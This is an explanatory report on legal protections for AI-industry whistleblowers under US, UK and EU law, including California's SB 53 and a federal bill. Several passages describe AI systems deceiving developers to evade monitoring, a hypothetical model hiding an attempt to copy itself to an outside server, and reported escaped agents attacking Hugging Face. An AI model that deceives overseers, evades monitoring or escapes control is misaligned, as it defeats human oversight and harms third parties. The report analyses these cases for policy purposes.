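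The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 pays whistleblowers more and also covers private companies, but it applies only to people who report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a manager at Digital Realty, reported suspected violations to senior management and lost his job. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not told the SEC. The ruling gives employees a reason to go straight to the SEC, although most companies would prefer that they complain internally first.

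Labour law covers less serious matters but lets employees speak to many more people. They may discuss pay and conditions with each other, and they can often take a workplace dispute to the press. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board held that even offering a severance agreement with sweeping confidentiality and non-disparagement terms is unlawful. The president appoints the Board's members, so its position on such questions tends to change with the administration.

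The National Labor Relations Act protects employees' complaints about their own working conditions, but usually not complaints made out of concern for other people. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about dangerous heat in a nursing home, because they had called on behalf of the residents. By the same reasoning, the Act would protect an engineer who complained publicly about exhausting hours before a model's release, but probably not one who complained about what the model might do to its users.

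California's section 1102.5 is the broadest of the US laws in the table because it covers suspected breaches of any federal, state or local rule. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, the law presumes retaliation until the employer produces evidence of another reason. But the section does not apply to employers' actions against employees who violate trade-secret confidentiality. A company could therefore argue that it fired an engineer for sending out secret test data rather than for reporting a crime. The federal immunity would stop a trade-secret suit over the same report, but it does not determine whether the engineer can get the job back.

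### Contracts that courts will not enforce

Judges can also refuse to enforce a secrecy agreement even when no whistleblower statute applies. Under a test the Supreme Court used in *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), a promise is unenforceable if the harm to the public from enforcing it outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In 1996 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to bar the drug company Astra from using settlements to stop staff from talking to the federal agency that investigates discrimination.

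An earlier case in the nuclear industry shows why such rules matter. Joseph Macktal lost his job at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas after raising safety concerns, then signed a settlement that restricted what he could say. According to KKC's *Don't Fear NDAs*, he later exposed the agreement and inspired others in the industry to come forward. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then banned terms that keep workers from giving it safety information.

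Void clauses can still silence people, as the noncompete studies suggest. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, considers NDAs unenforceable when they restrict cooperation with its investigations. But FTC officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate, or had withheld information, because of an NDA. Others cooperated only after warning the company under investigation, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

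Prosecutors can also discourage NDAs that deter whistleblowers. In early 2025, the Justice Department warned that if a company's NDAs deter reports of antitrust crimes, such as price-fixing, prosecutors would count this against the company when they decide on charges and recommend a sentence. This may worry a company more than a $148,000 penalty, but only if it is already under criminal investigation.

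### Lawful dangers and the press

Nearly all these US rules require the employee to suspect a violation of law. Suppose an engineer finds that an unreleased model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and the company decides to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity don't protect the engineer for reporting it. The company may well be able to enforce an NDA, and in most US states it can dismiss the engineer for almost any reason. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, fills part of this gap.

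Whistleblower statutes may not protect an employee even when the conduct they report is illegal. If a company lied to consumers about a chatbot's safety, the FTC would be the obvious agency to tell, but GAO notes that the FTC has no power to protect its informants from retaliation. An employee in California could rely on section 1102.5, but one in a state without such a law might have no protection.

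Unusually, federal law protects defence contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials, even if the danger breaks no law. An engineer at an AI company with a Pentagon contract might qualify, though no court seems to have decided whether an AI model can count as such a danger.

Going to a newspaper is even riskier. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, auditors at Boeing, told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* about weak financial controls, and the company fired them. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because the law's list of recipients for protected complaints does not include reporters. The same complaint could have been protected if they had sent it to a member of Congress.

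One argument for this restriction is that a regulator can check whether an allegation is true while keeping the trade secret confidential, which is impossible once a newspaper has published the secret. This argument holds only if some regulator has authority over the problem, and there may be none when an engineer is worried about a danger that is legal.

### Taking documents as evidence

A company can easily deny an allegation that has no documents to support it, but an employee who copies documents can face a separate lawsuit. The trade-secret immunity does not excuse unlawful access to the material. In the Unum case, the judge also thought the company was likely to win its claim for conversion (taking someone else's property). IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) describes another case in which a claim under the federal computer-fraud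 law went forward against an employee who had taken a laptop.

Courts usually ask whether the employee acted reasonably. In 2008 a federal appeals court listed six factors, including how the employee got the documents, who received them and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence some other way. Charles Erhart, an auditor at a San Diego bank, copied confidential files that included customer data. The bank sued him, but in 2017 a judge let him argue that public policy excused the copying. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation and related claims.

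Erhart waited about seven years for that verdict. An employee who copies a few files they already use at work, and gives them only to a lawyer or regulator, has a fair chance of a similar result. Someone who downloads a whole folder just in case looks much more like a defendant in an ordinary trade-secret suit. An employee can reduce the risk by telling the regulator which documents exist and where, so that the regulator can demand them from the company. This works only if the company hasn't deleted them by then.

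### Channels for classified information

People with security clearances can report wrongdoing to an agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff and contractors can also bring an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees. They normally go through the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the committees.

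This process broke down in 2019, after an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for several weeks, on legal advice that it did not qualify. The complaint eventually led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020 and about 17 other inspectors general in January 2025. Staff may reasonably doubt whether an inspector general whom the president can remove will protect them.

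Intelligence employees also have weak remedies for retaliation. They cannot sue over it under the whistleblower laws. They can complain to an inspector general and then ask for a review by a panel of three other inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the reasons for denying a security clearance cannot be reviewed in an ordinary employment appeal, and most intelligence employees cannot continue their careers without a clearance. Contractors such as Edward Snowden had even less protection until Congress extended it to them in 2018.

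None of these laws protects a person who gives classified information to the press. For unclassified information, ordinary federal employees have more protection than private ones. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off some flights. He lost his job, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that his disclosure could qualify for protection because it was forbidden only by an agency regulation, not by a statute. No equivalent federal law protects private employees who warn the press about public safety.

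### Britain's wider definition of whistleblowing

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who disclose some dangers even when no law has been broken. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed problems, including a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void. The worker can tell the employer, a lawyer or a regulator on an official list. Telling a reporter is protected only if it is reasonable in the circumstances and not done for personal gain, and the worker usually must have raised the matter before or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

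An engineer in London whose managers did not act on a warning about a dangerous model might therefore have legal protection for going to a newspaper, which US law would rarely give. But a tribunal has read "likely" in the Act to mean more probable than not. An engineer who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster might fail that test, however serious the disaster would be.

The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. A civil servant whose leak breaks the Official Secrets Act 1989 cannot use the whistleblowing rules to challenge a dismissal, even if the leak exposes a more serious wrong. The whistleblowing rules also do not excuse misconduct in gathering evidence. A teacher who broke into his school's computer network to prove that it was insecure lost his case in 2006, because the school had disciplined him for the break-in and not for reporting the problem.

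### What makes people come forward

*The Incentives Matrix* (2010), by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, compared the main legal tools for encouraging employees to report misconduct. The study described illegal conduct at work to more than 2,000 American employees and varied whether the law provided a reward, protection from retaliation, a duty to report, or a penalty for staying silent. When people found the misconduct outrageous, a duty worked well and money added little. Small rewards could even reduce reporting, perhaps because they made a moral act look like a poorly paid job. When people cared less about the misconduct, large rewards mattered much more. Participants also thought money would influence other people more than themselves, so their answers may understate its effect.

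These were stated intentions in an imaginary case. If they hold in practice, protection and a clear duty to report would do more than rewards to encourage reports from engineers who already believe that a model is dangerous, while rewards would help more with less alarming offences, such as misleading investors.

Evidence from real frauds is more favourable to rewards. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large US corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care companies often bill the government, and people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Other differences between health care and the rest of the economy could explain part of the gap.

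The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Total annual awards fell from $600 million in fiscal year 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025 (WNN, *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*), then rose to more than $158 million for 65 awards in 2026 (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). One award of over $50 million (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*, 2026) made up about a third of the 2026 total.

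Most people who send a tip to the SEC get no award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 48 people that year. That is about 0.3% of the remaining 15,000 tips, but the figure is only a rough guide to the odds because awards usually come years after the tip and one person can send several. An employee with a well-documented case is much more likely to get an award, but few could safely give up a career for that chance.

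Publicity can also prompt reports at little cost. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses an OSHA rule that limited press releases to penalties above a threshold. After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15% compared with places where the penalty fell below the threshold. The effect faded after about six months and appeared mainly in states with strong unions, which suggests that knowing where to complain helps little if workers still expect to lose their jobs for complaining.

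That expectation is often correct. In the frauds that Dyck and his colleagues studied, 82% of the employees whose names became known had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer, but a small research team may still be able to guess who knew a particular fact.

People who suffer retaliation seldom win a formal ruling. Richard Moberly examined the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley cases and found that OSHA ruled for the employee in only 3.6% of its decisions, and administrative judges did so in 6.5% of appeals. Many claims failed on technical points, such as a missed deadline or an employer the Act did not cover.

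Settlements are much more common than findings of retaliation. From 2018 to 2023, OSHA's retaliation cases under all its statutes produced 4,773 outcomes that GAO counts as positive for the employee. OSHA found retaliation in 203 of them, and the rest were settlements. The count does not show how much money people received or how many complaints failed. A settlement may cover a few months without work, but other companies in the industry may still be unwilling to hire a known whistleblower.

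## Whistleblower laws written for AI developers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, protects some AI company employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The legislature passed it in 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on the same subject, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts.

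California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies have probably passed the computing threshold since then, because leading developers keep training with more computing power.

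### Who can report a danger that is legal

Only a "covered employee" can use the new protection for lawful dangers. The Act defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
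- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A safety team member who tests models for deception clearly qualifies. A security engineer may also qualify, because the list includes the theft of model weights. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition to cover a large share of a developer's staff, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk.

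#### The threshold for a catastrophe

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, which does not include a fall in share prices.

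The harm must also come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help does not qualify, however large.

The single-incident rule can exclude large total harms. If a model is likely to cause ten separate accidents that each kill 40 people, no single accident passes the threshold, even though the total is 400 deaths.

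The Act sets no minimum probability, which favours the employee. A 5% chance of killing thousands of people could well be "foreseeable and material", although it might fail the British test. The employee also needs only reasonable cause for the belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

#### Recipients and contracts

A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The list of recipients also leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their own incident reports there.

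A frontier developer may not make or enforce any contract or policy that prevents these disclosures. The ban on enforcement covers NDAs that employees signed before 2026. An NDA can still forbid a covered employee from giving a newspaper the same information.

The protections have two other weak points. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, so an employee on a Pentagon project may have fewer rights than a colleague on a consumer product. The federal immunity from trade-secret suits does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so the developer could try to sue an employee who makes one. SB 53 would probably treat the suit as retaliation, but no court appears to have decided whether that would stop it.

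### Why any employee can report a breach of the Act

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state law to a public agency or to a manager who can investigate. SB 53 is a state law, so this protection covers employees who report suspected violations of it, even if their jobs have nothing to do with safety. SB 53 expressly preserves this right.

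This may protect more people than the rules for covered employees do, because SB 53 gives developers many duties they can breach. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

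Under SB 53, a company's false statement about its safeguards can itself be a violation. Before the law, an engineer who knew that a company had exaggerated its safeguards could go to the authorities only if the exaggeration broke some other law, such as the rules on misleading investors.

Outsiders can check some of these duties, such as whether a company has published a required document. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken the Act by failing to publish promised risk assessments with its latest models, including assessments of the risk of losing control of them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). But only insiders are likely to notice that a company has left something out of a confidential summary or skipped a step in its own framework. An earlier draft of the bill would have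 required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final Act has no such requirement, so its enforcement depends more on employees' reports.

Employees who rely on section 1102.5 have one disadvantage, because that section has an exception for trade secrets and SB 53's own protection for covered employees does not. A covered employee who sends the attorney general a confidential test report is therefore safer than a colleague from another department who sends the same report.

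### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report dangers and breaches anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and actions. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those the report accuses. This makes it harder for executives to claim later that they were not told.

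SB 53's anonymous reporting channel accepts any report made in good faith, but the law protects employees from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause. An employee who reports a sincere suspicion without reasonable cause may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them. LawAI notes that nothing expressly stops a company from trying to identify the person. This may be easy if, for example, only six people saw a test result.

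Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanently displayed notice or in writing once a year. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the Act overall but credits it for this requirement. Notices cost little, and the research on unenforceable noncompetes suggests that informing employees of their rights could help.

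### The penalty for retaliation

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but has to show that their disclosure probably contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees because companies usually control the records of why they dismissed someone.

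A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, if shown reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. Retaliation cases can take years, so a quick order could be worth more to an engineer than eventual damages. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees.

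The state's own penalty for retaliation is small, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 under the Labor Code. By comparison, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for each failure to report an incident, false statement or breach of its framework. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that can count as large, takes in $10,000 in about ten minutes and $1 million in about 17 hours.

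A large developer could face a penalty 100 times as high for hiding an incident as for firing the employee who reveals it. The gap matters less if the employee sues, because damages for a well-paid researcher could far exceed $10,000. But an employee who finds a new job within weeks may have small losses and little reason to spend years in court, so the company may pay almost nothing.

### Three people and three recipients

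Suppose an unreleased model at a large frontier developer in California deceives the company to evade its monitoring during ordinary internal use. Two employees, a safety evaluator and an infrastructure engineer, find out, and so does a self-employed tester on a short contract.

| | State attorney general | A manager | A newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety evaluator** | Protected, with reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act | Protected on the same terms, if the manager is above the evaluator or is a covered employee who can investigate | Not protected |
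| **Infrastructure engineer** | Protected for a suspected breach of law; probably not for a danger alone | Protected for a suspected breach, if the manager is above the engineer or can investigate | Not protected |
| **Contracted tester** | Not protected from losing the contract; immune from a trade-secret suit over a confidential report of a suspected breach | Not protected | Not protected |

The evaluator has the strongest position but still has to connect the model's evasion of its monitors to a possible catastrophe. That would be much easier if the model had hidden an attempt to copy itself to an outside server than if it had hidden a harmless shortcut, which might not qualify.

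The engineer's protection can depend on when they come forward. If the evasion is a critical safety incident and the company discovers it on 1 March, the company normally has until 16 March to report it. If the engineer goes to the attorney general on 5 March, there may be no breach yet. By 17 March, failing to report would be a breach, but the company's reports are confidential, so the engineer may not know whether it filed one. LawAI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident. The engineer could also argue that keeping the company's systems secure makes them a covered employee, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

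If the evasion had occurred in a test designed to provoke it, the company would have no incident to report, so the engineer would lose the most obvious breach to complain about. The evaluator could still report the test result as evidence of a catastrophic risk.

The main question for the tester is whether they are really self-employed. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are an employee. If the tester is employed by an outside testing firm, section 1102.5 limits what that firm can do to them, but the AI developer can still stop hiring the firm.

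None of the three has whistleblower protection for going to a newspaper, even if the company has ignored earlier warnings and the danger is imminent. The company can dismiss the evaluator or the engineer, end the tester's contract, and sue any of them under an NDA.

### Whether the limits are justified

The exclusion of contractors is the hardest limit to defend, because developers often hire outsiders for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so more people may soon be excluded.

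Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's AI bill narrowed who could qualify for protection. Opponents had strongly objected to the early drafts. When the San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to explain the changes, he said he could not recall the details.

There is a reasonable case for limiting reports of lawful dangers to covered employees. LawAI accepts that people responsible for these risks are usually best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. An engineer who sees one alarming log entry may not know that the safety team has already investigated it, but may also be the only person who saw it.

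A cyberattack in July 2026 shows how this could happen. Experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. Staff who run servers and networks are at least as likely as safety evaluators to notice such signs.

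SB 53 would probably not have protected an engineer who noticed the escaped agents and reported only the danger. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that such tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. If the engineer had reasonable cause to think those assurances were materially false statements about catastrophic risk, section 1102.5 would have protected a report to the attorney general. The engineer would have needed good legal advice to know to report the assurances as misleading.

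The usual reason for protecting reports to officials but not to newspapers is that officials can keep secrets. That reason is stronger for reports about AI, because evidence of how a model evaded its monitors could help someone else evade monitoring. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to other parts of government.

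But it is uncertain what those officials could do with a report. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The suit against OpenAI shows that the attorney general can sometimes act on a danger without an AI-specific rule. It relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate SB 53, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of deceptive safety claims as well as endangering the public. But he sued four months after the attack, and it is much less certain that he could have persuaded a judge to stop the tests beforehand on one employee's word.

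### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would fill several of these gaps nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, so it would protect the tester in the example.

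The bill protects reports of "AI violations" and "AI security vulnerabilities". An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire leading AI technology.

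The bill's protection for reports of security lapses is relevant to leaks as well as to safety, because companies should lose fewer secrets if their staff can safely point out weak security. A company could not punish an employee for a memo like Leopold Aschenbrenner's on weak security at OpenAI, as long as the employee sent it to someone with authority to address the problem.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) prefer the bill's standard to SB 53's because it does not require a danger to reach 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Courts have experience with the bill's phrase "substantial and specific danger" because federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees. However, a danger counts as an AI violation under the bill only if the company has also failed to respond appropriately. An engineer who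 discovers a problem in the morning and calls a regulator that afternoon may therefore have reported too early.

The bill would protect employees who report a problem to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with authority to address it. It does not list newspapers among the permitted recipients. It also protects only lawful acts, so it would not help someone who illegally passes on classified information.

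Someone who suffers retaliation would take the same route as under Sarbanes-Oxley, first to the Labor Department and then, if it was slow to decide, to federal court, where they could ask for a jury. A successful employee would get

- their job back with the same seniority
- twice their lost pay, with interest
- compensation for other losses, including legal costs.

An engineer who earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for six months would receive $300,000 in doubled back pay. That might be much less than the equity at stake, as it would have been for Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI. The bill does not mention equity, so an employee would have to claim it as compensation for other losses.

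Employees could not sign away these rights in a contract, and an employer could not force them into arbitration first. This would keep a company from moving a retaliation claim into a private process like the one Meta has used against Sarah Wynn-Williams. But the bill has no equivalent of SEC Rule 21F-17, so a company could keep a frightening NDA in its standard contract until an employee challenged it. The bill also would not reward whistleblowers with a share of any fine.

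#### Where the federal proposals stand

The bill is not law. Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the Senate health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill, to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass.

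Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Congress had not finished the bill by early December. An amendment proposed in the Senate becomes law only if it is in the final text that both chambers approve, and the president signs that text or Congress overrides his veto.

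The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues rate it below Grassley's bill. Three newer proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that none of them would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's protections should survive. The bills could also make whistleblowing more effective, because a federal regulator with power to stop a release could act on a warning that California's attorney general might only be able to pass on.

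Even groups that want strict AI laws give whistleblower protection a lower priority than some other measures. In a September letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other signatories asked for binding standards and independent testing, and mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserve attention.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

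New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are state laws on large AI developers that take effect on 1 January 2027. An early draft of RAISE protected whistleblowers, but the version New York's legislature passed in 2025 dropped those protections. Employees in New York still have section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than California's in two respects. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken, and it covers many independent contractors. Employees normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

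Illinois's general whistleblower law will protect employees who report breaches of SB 315, because those will be breaches of state law. Since January 2025 it has also protected good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers. An infrastructure engineer who has a serious worry but doesn't suspect a breach may therefore be better protected in New York or Illinois than in California, where most of the leading developers are.

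The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extended the directive to cover breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive protected someone who reported a breach of the AI Act only if the same conduct also broke other rules it covered, such as those on product safety or privacy.

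| Law | Covers contractors | Covers a danger that breaks no law | Can cover the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, for covered employees and catastrophic risks | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | Yes, if the employer fails to respond properly | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Many of them | Yes | No |
| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Yes | No | Yes, under conditions |

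The directive also covers job applicants, shareholders, volunteers, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The protection for relatives could matter in AI because, as LawAI notes, couples often both work in the industry. A whistleblower who has reasonable grounds to think a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking an NDA, and can use the directive as a defence to a trade-secret suit.

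A person can go to the press if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months. They can go straight to the press if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authority would probably do nothing or might be colluding with the company. The contracted tester in the example might therefore be protected for talking to a newspaper if based in Paris, while even the safety evaluator would not be in San Francisco.

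The directive protects a report of danger only if the danger involves a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. A company that ignores strong evidence of such a risk has probably breached that duty, and an employee can report the breach under the directive.

In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the rules will apply from August 2028. Employees cannot report breaches of these rules until the rules take effect. The postponement does not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025.

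In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, opened an encrypted reporting channel. People can submit reports in any official EU language, receive updates and answer questions without giving their names. An engineer in California can use it too, but if their employer then fires them, a European court probably couldn't do much about it. For someone employed in California, the channel's anonymity is probably more useful than the directive's protection.

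### What companies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation and provides an anonymous hotline. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, assessed seven leading AI companies in the summer of 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. Job applicants could not compare how the other six would treat an employee's report.

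Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, promised in October 2024 to let staff anonymously report failures to follow it. It also said that any non-disparagement clause the company used would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. This second promise goes further than SB 53 by allowing public criticism, but it does not permit staff to publish confidential test results.

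Several companies have made similar promises in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI signed its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The safety chapter calls for companies to promote a healthy attitude to risk among staff, for example by reminding workers of the whistleblowing policy every year and not retaliating against those who give authorities information about systemic risks.

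SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its published framework and explain any material change within 30 days, which makes promises in the framework harder to abandon than those in an ordinary company policy. If the framework includes a promise not to punish people who report safety problems, breaking that promise could be a breach of the framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million instead of $10,000. Companies may therefore prefer to keep such promises in a separate document.

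### The first claims

No retaliation suit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest case is Devin Kim's suit against xAI, filed in a California court in June. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim joined in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership role. He says that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, resisted his attempts to add safeguards to xAI's Grok chatbot and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. xAI had not responded to the allegations when the report appeared.

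Kim lost his job more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so he is relying on California's older rules against retaliation and wrongful dismissal. One of them, section 1102.5, requires a suspected violation of law, so he alleges in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A prediction of future violations may not be enough. Under SB 53, a covered employee fired for the same warnings in 2026 could have argued simply that the danger was catastrophic.

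Proving why a company fired someone will remain difficult. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof was designed for this kind of dispute, but a chatbot's danger to children would rarely meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

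Some employees have influenced policy without using any of these laws. People involved in negotiating a bipartisan Senate safety bill said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation over fears about AI was a large part of the motivation for it, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Someone who resigns in public can state an opinion without disclosing a secret, so an NDA is much less of an obstacle. But they lose their job and their access, and they cannot hand over the evidence.

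Employees may already have sent confidential reports to California's attorney general. From 1 January 2027, he must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about those he has reviewed from covered employees. A low number would be hard to interpret, because companies might be fixing problems internally, employees might be afraid to report, or few might know they are covered.
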